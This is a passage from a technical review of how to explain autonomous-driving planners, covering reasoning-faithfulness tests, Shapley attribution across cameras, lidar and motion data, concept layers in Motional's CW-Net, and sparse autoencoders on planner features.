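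They also checked whether the unedited reasoning matched the path. When AutoVLA wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, the figure was 71 of 155, about what chance would give. AutoVLA's text describes its path well but has little influence on it. The model also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path. Alpamayo-1.5's text influences the path but doesn't predict its direction. This mismatch may partly come from the measure, because Alpamayo often writes that it will "nudge" to one side of its lane, and on a bend the curve of the road could easily outweigh a nudge.

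In a separate test, the researchers used a generative model to paint out the object mentioned in the reasoning. The object consistently disappeared from the new reasoning, so the reasoning depends on the images. But the new path didn't always match the manoeuvre described in the new reasoning.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared models instead of editing their text. It includes 7,285 questions about which objects in a scene affect the car and what would happen if something changed, and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Across the models, accuracy on the questions was not statistically related to the accuracy of the planned paths. When a prompt described a change to the scene, most models either overreacted or kept the path they had planned for the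 original scene. Thirteen models is a small sample for detecting a correlation, and language models helped produce the reference paths. Still, the result does not support the idea that a planner that explains a scene well also uses that explanation to plan.

### Whether closed-loop tests help

Copying should fail once the planner's own actions move the car, because there is no longer a human driver to copy. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern of low error on recordings and poor performance in use. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats open-loop scores, which are measured on recordings, as auxiliary indicators that can hide failures.

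Song's closed-loop results support this only in part. Removing all the motion data and the route lowered the planner's score by 38 points in the open-loop test and 13 in the closed-loop test, so relying on them helped less in the closed-loop test. But the planner without images still scored as well as the full one, and its collision rate over three seconds was similar, at 2.5 per cent against 2.2.

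The test's design probably explains why it didn't expose the blind planner. The scores cover at most three seconds, and a car that continues smoothly for three seconds rarely hits anything. The other road users follow their recorded paths, which were compatible with the human driver's motion. A planner that roughly continues that motion therefore stays out of their way without seeing them.

The newer experiments don't settle the question, because Manalu and Chembu and their colleagues compared planned paths on recorded scenes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, recommends tests that intervene on the reasoning and evaluate closed-loop behaviour. The most useful closed-loop test for a copying planner would begin just before the driver's action has to change. For example, the car at dusk would be cruising at a constant speed when the pedestrian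 steps out, so the speed log would contain no braking to copy.

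## Dividing credit among cameras, lidar and motion data

Blanking a whole stream shows how well a planner performs without it, but the result can mislead if another stream contains the same evidence. In the dusk scene, the cameras or the lidar alone may be enough to make the planner brake for the pedestrian. Removing one stream at a time would then make both seem unimportant, even though the car wouldn't brake for her if both were removed.

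### How often the evidence overlaps

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran two separate detectors on the nuScenes validation set, one with cameras only and one with lidar only. They recorded which of them found each of 187,544 annotated objects:

| Objects | Both | Lidar only | Camera only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 22.4% | 8.6% | 31.2% |
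| Cars | 52.1% | 19.6% | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 37.1% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 38.7% |
| Within 10 m | 70.9% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 46.2% | 22.8% | 11.3% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 30.2% | 26.9% | 7.7% | 35.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 18.8% | 3.8% | 58.3% |

The lidar detector found 81 per cent of the objects that the camera detector found. If their detections were independent, the two detectors would have only 28 per cent of all objects in common, so they tend to find the same easy objects and miss the same hard ones. The overlap is largest within 10 metres, where a planner has the least time to react.

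Lidar-only detections outnumber camera-only detections in every distance band. They are twice as common between 10 and 30 metres, where camera-only detections peak, though Cao and colleagues take that peak as evidence that lidar does not clearly dominate at close range. Of the five object types they list, traffic cones are the only one that the camera alone detects more often than the lidar alone.

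The percentages also depend on the detectors. With an older camera detector, the camera-only share for pedestrians fell from 13.7 to 6.4 per cent. They measure only how often both sensors contain enough evidence for some detector, and a planner that receives data from both sensors might still use just one.

### Averaging over every order

In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. To apply it to a planner, an engineer treats the streams as players and gives each set of streams $S$ a value $v(S)$, which measures how closely the planner reproduces its original decision when it receives only those streams. For a trajectory, one option is

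$$v(S) = 1 - \frac{D(S)}{D(\varnothing)}$$

where $D(S)$ is the average gap between the original trajectory and the one planned from $S$, with baseline values in place of the other streams. $D(\varnothing)$ is the gap when baseline values replace all the streams. The value is then 0 with no streams and 1 with all of them.

Braking strength works in the same way. Suppose a planner for the dusk scene has these invented values, where C stands for the cameras, L for the lidar and M for the motion data:

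| Streams present | None | C | L | M | C, L | C, M | L, M | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking reproduced | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Adding the streams one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, gives the following contributions:

| Order | Cameras add | Lidar adds | Motion data add |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, L, M | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C, M, L | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
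| L, C, M | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| L, M, C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| M, C, L | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| M, L, C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. For $n$ streams, the general formula for stream $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all streams and $|S|$ is the number of streams in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the streams in $S$ come before stream $i$.

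Removing one stream at a time from the full set gives a different ranking. Removing only the cameras or only the lidar lowers the value from 1.0 to 0.9, while removing only the motion data lowers it to 0.7. The motion data therefore rank first by removal, although they rank last by Shapley value.

Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. Removal shows what would happen if one stream failed while the others kept working, which an engineer needs to know when planning for a broken sensor. It gives no stream credit for overlapping evidence, so the three removal losses add up to only 0.5 and half of the braking goes uncredited. The Shapley value shows how much of the braking to credit to the evidence in each stream, and it divides the credit for overlapping evidence among the streams that share it.

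*Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which applies the Shapley value to speech recognition from sound and video, explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Interchangeable streams get equal shares, and a stream that never changes the value gets zero. If the value is the sum of two quantities, each stream's share is the sum of its shares of those quantities.

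An average can hide a lot, though. The cameras' 0.37 comes from contributions between 0.1 and 0.7, and a stream that added 0.37 in every order would have the same score. An interaction score tells these cases apart. For cameras and lidar without motion data, it is the value of having both, minus the value of each alone:

$$0.7 - 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.5$$

With motion data present, the same calculation gives $1.0 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.2 = -0.6$, where the 0.2 from motion data alone has to be added back. The average of the two results is −0.55, which shows strong overlap between cameras and lidar. For cameras and motion data the average is +0.05, so their contributions are almost independent. These scores need no extra forward passes, since the planner has already run on all eight sets.

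### Choosing what counts as a contribution

The value can measure the planner's output or its accuracy. Suppose lidar points from a cloud of exhaust make a planner brake on an empty road. The lidar deserves most of the credit for the braking, but it would get a negative score if the value measured how well the plan matched a human driver's. *Dr. SHAP-AV* credits inputs for the model's output, whether or not it is correct. Makansi and colleagues chose accuracy for their study of predicted paths, and mention uncertainty as another option. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026), accuracy is the usual choice when the players are whole types of input. An engineer explaining one braking decision should use the output, because the question is why the car braked.

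Using accuracy to assign credit causes a further problem when the output is a set of coordinates. *Towards Balanced Multi-Modal Learning in 3D Human Pose Estimation* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used Shapley values to compare colour images, lidar, radar and WiFi signals as inputs to a network that estimates the positions of a person's joints. The predictions from radar and WiFi hardly varied from one sample to the next. A constant guess near the average pose can still have a small error, so a Shapley value based on squared error can give credit to an input that contributes almost no information.

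An input stream to a planner could receive the same kind of undeserved credit. Most driving in nuScenes is straight ahead, so a stream that always led the planner to "continue straight at 8 metres per second" would reduce the error without providing any information about the street.

Qi and colleagues instead measure the correlation between predicted and true coordinates across a batch of samples, because a constant prediction has no useful correlation with the true coordinates. But a correlation over many samples can't explain a single decision. It also isn't affected by scale, so a planner that always brakes half as hard as it should could have a perfect correlation.

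Qi and colleagues replace the features of missing inputs with zeros. As with other tests that remove whole sensors, the results are more trustworthy if the network was also trained on examples with missing sensors.

### What drives disagreement between detectors

Cao and colleagues also used Shapley values, but they divided credit among properties of objects. They trained a classifier to predict whether both detectors, one or neither would find an object, using properties such as its distance, direction, type, size and number of lidar points. They then calculated how much each property contributed to the prediction.

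A missing property needs a replacement, and Cao and colleagues take it from other objects in the same distance band. Otherwise, the calculation might give a pedestrian 45 metres away the hundreds of lidar points of a nearby truck. With this restriction, the most important property changes with distance:

| Distance | Most important property | Share of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m | number of lidar points | 0.36 |
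| 10 to 30 m | type of object | 0.23 |
| 30 to 50 m | size of object | 0.34 |
| Beyond 50 m | distance | 0.40 |

In the attribution calculated over all distances together, lidar points ranked first, distance second and type third, so distance looked important everywhere. Within 10 metres, distance ranked only fourth.

Replacing the top three properties with their band averages changed the prediction 5 to 34 per cent more than replacing the top three from a method that ignores the bands. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this test favours their method, because the replacement values also come from the band. The classifier is also weakest when only the camera finds the object, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.45, compared with 0.76 when both detectors find it.

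These attributions explain when two separate detectors disagree. They don't show which sensor a combined camera-lidar network used, let alone why a planner braked. They also leave out lighting and weather, which nuScenes doesn't record for each object, so the study can't show whether lidar makes up for what the cameras lose at dusk.

### Splitting a network's output by sensor

Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, measure more directly how a driving network uses its sensors. Their method takes a trained network that marks vehicles on a bird's-eye view and splits its output into a camera part, a lidar or radar part, and a constant part. The split takes two forward passes, whereas exact Shapley values need $2^n$ passes for $n$ inputs.

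In an ordinary forward pass, they record how much each activation unit (a step that lets some signals through and blocks others) scales its input. They then freeze those factors and the scaling in the normalisation layers, which makes the network linear. In a linear network, the contributions of the inputs simply add up:

$$F(x_c, x_l) = \hat{F}(x_c, 0) + \hat{F}(0, x_l) + \hat{F}(0, 0)$$

$F$ is the original network and $\hat{F}$ the frozen one, with camera input $x_c$ and lidar input $x_l$.

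To test the split, Park and colleagues replaced one sensor's data with an unrelated sample. When they replaced the lidar data, the new lidar part had a correlation of only 0.09 with the original, while the camera part kept a correlation of 1.00. The camera result follows almost automatically from freezing the network. Replacing the camera images was less successful. The new camera part still had a correlation of 0.44 with the original, probably partly because the frozen factors come from the original scene.

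Freezing also hides overlapping evidence. Suppose a network computes a pedestrian signal from camera evidence $c$ and lidar evidence $l$:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - c - l)$$

The signal is 1 if either $c$ or $l$ is 1, and 0 if neither is. When both are 1, the unit that computes the maximum has a negative input and blocks it. Freezing keeps that input blocked, so the camera and lidar parts are both 0 and the constant part is 1. Shapley values would give each sensor 0.5. A real network has thousands of such units and won't fail so completely, but Park and colleagues report that the constant part can detect some vehicles, which they attribute to constant effects and interactions.

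They also ran the replacement test on SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values. When they replaced the lidar data, the camera's attribution correlated at only 0.71 with its original. Combining SHAP with their own method raised this to 0.92, which they count as an improvement because it separates the sensors more cleanly. But when the camera and lidar evidence overlaps, replacing the lidar data should change the camera's credit. If the new lidar sweep doesn't contain the pedestrian, the cameras are the only evidence of her and should get more credit.

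The method divides a detector's output among the sensors, but doesn't do the same for a driving plan. Attention layers also multiply features from different sensors, and Park and colleagues say their method can't fully assign those products to one sensor. This may be a serious limitation, since most recent planners are transformers, which use attention layers.

### Networks that choose a sensor

A designer can also build the network so that its use of sensors is visible. Fang and Choromanska did this in *Multi-modal Experts Network for Autonomous Driving* (2020) for a one-sixth-scale truck that steered itself along a building's corridors with three cameras and a lidar. A small gating network takes all four inputs and picks one. Only the chosen sensor's data go through the larger network that extracts features for steering.

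This gives a stronger guarantee than an attention weight, because when the gate selects the lidar, the cameras can affect the steering only by influencing that selection. Each decision takes 36 million operations when the gate selects the lidar and 58 million when it selects a camera, compared with 205 million for a network that processes everything. Both designs had an average squared steering error of 0.026 in tests that each disabled different sensors or parts of the lidar's view.

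But when the lidar was fully working, the gate always selected the lidar. Its choice is then a true explanation but not very informative, because it is the same in a straight corridor and in a sharp turn. A network with lidar alone had an error of 0.020, the same as the gated network with working lidar, so the cameras were useful only as a backup. A second gate, which selects a 60-degree section of the lidar's view, gives more information about individual decisions.

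Fang and Choromanska also pushed the gate towards a single sensor during training by adding a penalty for spreading the weight over several inputs. Without the penalty, the weights were closer together. When two sensors contain the same evidence, such a gate gives all the credit to one of them, whereas Shapley values would give half to each.

Cao and colleagues added a layer to existing detectors that acts as a softer gate. For every cell of the bird's-eye view, it computes a camera weight and a lidar weight that sum to one, based partly on a map of where each sensor has been reliable. Adding the layer to BEVFusion raised mean average precision from 68.5 to 69.6, compared with 68.8 when the layer was retrained without the map. An engineer can read the weights, but as with attention-based sensor shares, a camera weight of 0.7 doesn't mean that the cameras supplied 70 per cent of the detection.

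### A proposal: streams first, then regions

Published methods could be combined into a two-step explanation of a planner that uses cameras, lidar and motion data, but none of the works discussed here has tested this.

The first step is to divide the credit among the three streams. They have $2^3 = 8$ subsets, which take 0.4 seconds to run at 50 milliseconds per forward pass. Treating the six cameras separately, along with the lidar and the motion data, gives $2^8 = 256$ subsets and takes 13 seconds. Both are fast enough for a developer, and the 256 runs include the first eight.

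The split of credit can depend on how the inputs are grouped. Suppose the front camera, the front-right camera and the lidar would each be enough to make the planner brake. If they count as three separate inputs, each gets a third of the credit, so the cameras together get two-thirds. If the two cameras count as one input, they get half between them and the lidar gets the other half. An engineer should therefore choose the grouping before looking at the results, or report the results for both groupings.

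The second step is to search within each stream that matters. For the cameras, this could mean using Yang and colleagues' region search, which can stop after a set number of regions. For the lidar, it could mean deleting voxels at random, and for the motion data, replacing a few time windows. A stream with a Shapley value near zero may still matter, because large positive and negative contributions can cancel out. This is easy to check using the individual contributions from the first step.

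The search results depend heavily on the state of the other streams. In the worked example, the cameras add only 0.1 when the lidar and motion data are both present, so a search in that setting would have almost no effect to explain, and the pedestrian might barely appear on the map. When the motion data is present but the lidar is replaced by its baseline, the cameras add 0.7. A search in that setting would show which image regions the planner can use, but not whether it needed them when the lidar was working. Running both searches would distinguish the regions the planner can use from those it needed.

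The camera search would take most of the time. Yang and colleagues needed 21 minutes for a UniAD frame, so searching the cameras in both settings would take 42 minutes. The lidar would add about five minutes, with 3,000 runs in each of two settings. Spending that long on each decision is practical for a few dozen puzzling ones, but not for a whole dataset.

### Objects as the unit

Overlap between sensors is less of a problem if the engineer removes an object from every stream at once. For the pedestrian, this means removing her from the images, the lidar sweep and any earlier frames the planner stores, and removing the braking she caused from the speed log. In the worked example, removing both the cameras and the lidar lowers the value by 0.8. Removing only the pedestrian from both should lower it by about as much if nothing else in them matters.

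Several objects can still provide overlapping reasons to brake, such as two pedestrians crossing together. Shapley values work here too, with objects as players. Running all 32,768 subsets of fifteen objects takes 27 minutes. Sampling 100 random orders would give an estimate in about 1,500 runs, or 75 seconds.

*Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (2024) uses Shapley values in a similar way to divide credit for a predicted path among the past path, neighbouring road users, traffic signs and map data. Removing one of these consistently from real camera and lidar recordings is much harder than removing it from a list of inputs.

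Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem by giving their planner, *PlanT*, objects instead of sensor data. PlanT is a transformer for the CARLA simulator. Each nearby vehicle is one token with six numbers for its speed, position, heading and size, and the route is a few more tokens. Another token collects information from the others, and the planner computes the trajectory from it. A vehicle's relevance score is this token's total attention to it over all layers and heads.

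To test the scores, Renz and colleagues let a rule-based driver see only the vehicle with the highest score and compared its driving with its normal performance:

| How the vehicle was chosen | Share of normal driving score |
|---|---|
| Nearest to the car | 29% |
| Largest change when removed, in a convolutional planner | 83% |
| Most attention, in PlanT | 97% |

PlanT's attention therefore usually identifies the vehicle that matters most for safe driving. But the test measures which vehicles affect the rule-based driver's decisions, and PlanT might give the right vehicle high attention without using it to plan. The test also doesn't show that attention is a better method than removal, because the two scores come from different planners. Removing vehicles one at a time from PlanT's input would have settled both points.

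Object scores cover only the objects in the list. The original PlanT has no tokens for pedestrians, so it could not brake for the woman at dusk or give her a score. The version that uses real sensor data gets its list from a detector, so the explanation also leaves out any object the detector misses.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, added pedestrians, static objects and traffic lights, then edited scenes to see how the planner reacted. In one scene, a warning sign and a row of traffic cones blocked the car's lane, and the planner steered around them. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they removed only the cones, it planned a path straight into the sign. The planner had learned to react to cones and to ignore the sign and the obstacle's position. Removing the cones one by one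 might not have revealed this, since the remaining cones could have triggered the swerve.

These are a few hand-edited examples, but another team found the same weakness when the planner was driving. *Fail2Drive* (2026) reports that PlanT 2.0 took extensive evasive action around a single mailbox that was on the centre line but didn't block its path. This is probably because a small object there resembles a traffic cone at roadworks. An object-level attribution would correctly give the mailbox a high score, because the planner presumably wouldn't have swerved without it. But the score would be the same whether the planner had recognised a mailbox or reacted to it as a cone.

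## Concepts inside the planner: a Motional robotaxi and a sparse autoencoder

To find out whether PlanT 2.0 treated the mailbox as a traffic cone, an engineer has to look inside the network. By the last few layers, a planner has combined all the information it uses into one vector for each candidate path, and in some planners that vector has only a few hundred numbers. The planner already computes these vectors, and they contain far fewer numbers to explain than the 26 million in one round of camera images.

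The numbers in such a vector are unlabeled, though. Researchers can insert a layer whose outputs match concepts chosen in advance, such as "close to cyclist", or they can use an algorithm to break the vector into recurring features and then work out what each feature stands for.

### A layer of named concepts

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), a planner with a layer of chosen concepts inserted into it. The team, from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional, ran it in a real car. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in September 2026, and MIT News summarises that version in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

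The planner receives no camera images or lidar points. A separate perception module processes those and passes on a symbolic description of the scene: the car itself, other road users, the map and the route. One network turns this description into a vector $h$, and another proposes candidate trajectories $\tau_1$ to $\tau_k$. An encoder $E$ combines the scene with each trajectory, and a reward layer $R$ scores the result:

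$$r_i = R\big(E(h, \tau_i)\big)$$

The reward measures how closely a trajectory resembles human driving, which the planner learned from 80 hours of expert driving. The car follows the trajectory with the highest reward.

CW-Net replaces the reward layer with a concept classifier $C$ and a new reward layer $R'$:

$$r'_i = R'\big(C(E(h, \tau_i))\big)$$

For each trajectory, the classifier gives every concept a probability, and these probabilities are the new reward layer's only input. Kenny and colleagues trained both layers together while keeping the rest of the network frozen. They used scenario labels, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", to train the classifier to recognize the concepts, and the original planner's choices to train the new reward layer to pick the same trajectories.

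MIT News reports 130 million scenes, each labelled with several concepts. At ten scenes a second, that would be about 3,600 hours of driving. The 2024 preprint reports between 70.5 million and 423 million training examples, so either the data changed between versions or the two sources' figures refer to different things.

The preprint reports that the extra layer changed every measure of the planner's driving by less than 1 per cent in closed-loop simulations on nuPlan. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in a nuPlan contest, although it did slightly worse when starting from a stop.

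The concepts themselves were much less accurate. On held-out data in the preprint, the classifier had an average recall of 77 per cent and a precision of 23 per cent. It found most of the scenes with a given label, but less than a quarter of the concepts it reported matched the labels. For "close to cyclist", the F1 score was 0.00. Some apparent false alarms may come from incomplete labels, since a car can be close to a cyclist and approaching a stopped vehicle at once. Even so, these figures don't fit MIT News' statement that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the validation results published with the *Nature* paper also contain classification errors.

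### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because its reward layer takes only the concept values as input. If an engineer changed the value for "approaching stopped vehicle", the rewards would change exactly as they do when that value changes on the road. A model that writes out its reasoning, by contrast, can often plan without using that text.

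This guarantee of faithfulness covers only the step from concepts to trajectory. It doesn't ensure that the concepts describe the street accurately. If the classifier wrongly detects a stopped vehicle on an empty road, that concept value can still cause the car to stop.

The percentages on the dashboard can also mislead people about which concept decided the matter. The display shows the values for the chosen trajectory, while the choice depends on how the values differ between trajectories. Suppose the reward layer simply multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results, and the planner is comparing two paths:

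| Concept | Value for stopping | Value for driving on | Weight | Contribution to the gap in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to another vehicle | 80% | 80% | −1 | 0 |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 40% | 10% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Close to cyclist | 5% | 5% | −1 | 0 |

In this invented case, the car stops because of the concept at 40 per cent. "Close to another vehicle" lowers both rewards equally, so it doesn't affect the choice, but a safety driver who saw it at 80 per cent on the dashboard would naturally take it as the reason for stopping. Showing the differences between the best stopping path and the best path that drives on would avoid this mistake.

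The concept labels describe types of scene, and all the candidate trajectories share the same scene. If the classifier reproduced the labels perfectly, every candidate would have the same concept values and the reward layer couldn't tell them apart. Since CW-Net drives almost as well as the original planner, its concept values must also carry information about the trajectories. A value named "approaching stopped vehicle" may therefore partly encode whether the trajectory slows down, whatever the reason.

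The guarantee also covers only the planner. Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account of the work, that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. But he also describes a car that stopped for a cyclist when no concept had triggered the braking.

### Three stops on a closed course

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. An engineer and a researcher rode along, and a screen showed the detected objects, the planned path and the concept percentages. Tomov describes the software as an earlier experimental planner with notable gaps.

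In one test, the car kept stopping shortly before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the reason, but the screen showed "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver manually moved the car away from them, the concept's probability fell and the car set off again. According to the preprint, this test used a variant of CW-Net. The Rundown describes the concepts as feeding into the choice of trajectory only for the principal architecture, so the guarantee may not cover this test. The evidence from moving the car doesn't depend on that guarantee, although the move changed the car's position as well as its distance from the parked cars.

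Elsewhere, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, and its speed and the concept value followed nearly the same curves as before. After aligning the curves in time, the researchers measured distances of 1.12 and 1.6 between those with and without the cone, compared with an average of more than 200 for random pairs of events.

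Removing the cone shows that the cone didn't cause the stop. This test gives weaker support to the claim that the planner matched the place to training scenes with a stopped vehicle. Because the encoder combines the scene with the planned path, a path that comes to a halt could raise this concept by itself. The peak before the stop doesn't rule that out, since a plan to stop also comes before the stop. Comparing the concept across all the candidate paths at that moment would help, because if it was high even for the paths that continued, something in the scene must have raised it.

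The third series of tests involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the "close to cyclist" concept stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this and began to engage self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based system had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

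The driver was right to be more careful, but the low reading was ambiguous. The classifier had an F1 score of zero for this concept, so the reading would probably have been low near any cyclist. The planner could have been missing the cyclist, or reacting to the cyclist without this one concept registering it. The researchers had to inspect the planner's inputs and trajectories to find out which. They suggest that more training scenes with cyclists, or a different training loss, might fix the concept. More examples wouldn't help much unless the team also gave the planner the inputs it lacked.

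### What a heat map might have suggested

A heat map for the cone stop would depend on the method. A gradient or attention map could easily have highlighted the cone, since the car stopped right next to it, and reinforced the driver's mistaken belief that the cone caused the stop. Masking the cone would have shown that it didn't. The team ran the same test physically when it took the cone away.

A heat map could not have highlighted the stopped vehicle, because that vehicle did not exist. With luck, a masking search over the whole scene might have found what activated the concept, perhaps the shape of the kerb or a parked car further on. The engineer would then know where to look but would still have to guess why that feature made the car stop. The concept suggests a reason for the stop but does not show which part of the scene triggered it.

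For the cyclist, the result would depend on which part of the system the heat map explained:

| Output explained | Likely score for the cyclist | What an engineer might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of the cyclist | High | The car has noticed the cyclist |
| Planned trajectory | Near zero | The planner ignores the cyclist |
| Braking of the whole car, by masking | High | The car brakes for the cyclist |

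All three conclusions would be correct, but only a map of the planned trajectory would show the danger, at least as clearly as the concept reading. A map of the detection, the most familiar kind, would be the most falsely reassuring. The engineer could therefore have found this fault with an input attribution, provided they had chosen the planner's own output as the target.

### Whether people understood the car better

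In the 2024 preprint, 120 people took part in an online study that recreated the three stops. One group received CW-Net's explanations and the other generic ones. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief, for example that the cone had made the car stop. The average rating was 3.37 (SD 1.63) with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 (SD 0.89) with the generic ones.

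The preprint reports a Cohen's $d$ of 1.58, so the gap between the two groups' averages was 1.58 times the typical spread within a group. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random person from the group with generic explanations would agree with the mistaken belief more strongly than a random person from the other group about 87 per cent of the time.

That is a large effect, but the task was fairly easy. The participants who saw CW-Net's explanations had been given an alternative to the driver's belief, and the study measured whether they then doubted that belief. It didn't test whether they could spot a wrong explanation. In all three situations, the researchers already knew that the driver had been mistaken and that the display suggested a better explanation. A concept display with a precision of 23 per cent would also sometimes lead people to give up a correct belief, and the study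 included no such case.

The published paper includes studies that come closer to testing prediction. The Rundown reports that one asked nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts to anticipate the car's behaviour. Another, on situational awareness, used data from 99 people to compare concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Both The Rundown and MIT News report that explanations improved predictions, and The Rundown adds that in the 99-person study they did so even for surprising events. Neither article gives effect sizes, so the *Nature* results can't be compared here with the 1.58 from the preprint.

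Giving the other group speed and steering information makes the comparison stronger than giving it a generic explanation, because that information is useful. The road recordings have a weakness, however. A person was driving the car when Motional made them in Las Vegas, so the concepts could not have caused the car's movements. Tomov's article says that the team deployed CW-Net on a private track and on public roads, which could give the impression that it controlled the car in city traffic.

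None of these studies shows that the display prevents crashes. According to the project page, as cited in The Rundown, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a production display would have to avoid distracting them. A safety driver in the dusk scene lacks that time. In the cyclist tests, the driver became aware of the low reading over several runs and used it to decide how fast to begin the next one.

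### Features that nobody chose

A concept list can only include what its designers thought of. If a planner stops because of wet leaves and the list has no concept for them, the reward layer still needs that information to make the same choice. Either CW-Net loses the information and drives differently, or the information is encoded in the value of another concept, whose name doesn't describe it. CW-Net's driving scores changed little, which suggests that it didn't lose much.

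Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, started without a list. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of learned features. Researchers had already used such networks on language models, where one internal number often responds to several unrelated things. If $x$ is the vector for one trajectory, the autoencoder computes feature activations $z$ and rebuilds the vector from them:

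$$x \approx Dz$$

Each column of $D$ is one feature's pattern. Training makes the rebuilt vector as close to the original as possible while allowing only the $k$ highest activations to be above zero. Because only a few features can be active for each trajectory, the autoencoder works best when each feature captures something that recurs across many scenes, such as a car ahead. An extra term in the training loss revives features that have stopped activating.

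Motzkus and Bernhard applied this to GTRS and iPAD, two end-to-end planners that score candidate trajectories using camera images and motion data. They used the vector just before the scoring module because it should contain all the planner's information about a trajectory, and the module computes the scores directly from it. They trained the autoencoder without changing the planner, then inserted it before the scoring module, which received the rebuilt vector instead of the original.

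The table shows some of the versions tested on GTRS. The match with motion data is calculated by taking the highest correlation that any single feature has with speed, with acceleration and with driving command, then averaging these values. The driving score combines measures such as progress, lane keeping and collisions, and higher is better.

| Type of autoencoder | Features | Active at once | Variance explained | Match with motion data | Driving score |
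|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| Top-k | 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 99.6% | 0.79 | 0.524 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 87.3% | 0.53 | 0.151 |

Matryoshka autoencoders learn general features first and more specific ones later. Archetypal autoencoders build each feature as a blend of real samples. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect the archetypal version did badly because it memorised individual drives, since the NAVSIM dataset contains several moments from the same drive.

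They favour a medium-sized top-k version with 256 features, which matches the motion data best. Larger versions spread speed and acceleration over several features. But the planner drives worse with 256 features than with 1,024, even though the smaller version explains slightly more of the variance. The half a per cent of variance it misses evidently includes something that matters for driving. Explained variance gives most weight to whatever varies most in the vector, but a planner's score can depend on a detail that hardly varies.

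An explanation based on these features therefore applies to the planner with the autoencoder inserted. CW-Net has the same limitation, because its new reward layer only imitates the old one, but its measured loss in driving quality was under 1 per cent. The comparison of autoencoders doesn't include the unmodified GTRS, so it doesn't show how much driving quality even the best version loses.

### Giving the features names

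The autoencoder's features are identified only by number. To find out what feature 162 stands for, Motzkus and Bernhard looked up the scenes in which it was most active and searched for something they had in common. They also grouped features that tend to be active together, which avoids having to label each one separately. One group responded to junctions and lane markings, another to following other road users, and another to straight roads.

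Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type or colour. A person who labels a feature "car ahead" after looking at ten images would miss these differences. The scenes that activate a feature most strongly are also the extreme ones, so a label that fits them may not fit the hundreds of scenes that activate it only weakly. Motzkus and Bernhard accept that some features won't correspond to any clear concept and that a complete dictionary is generally not feasible.

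The number of active features also makes short explanations difficult. The version with 256 features has 64 active for every trajectory, so someone still has to pick out the few that mattered.

### Active features and features that mattered

A feature's activation shows how strongly the planner registered something. Its attribution shows how much that contributed to a particular score. Motzkus and Bernhard compute attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to the contributions:

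$$R_i = R_{\text{out}} \cdot \frac{c_i}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}$$

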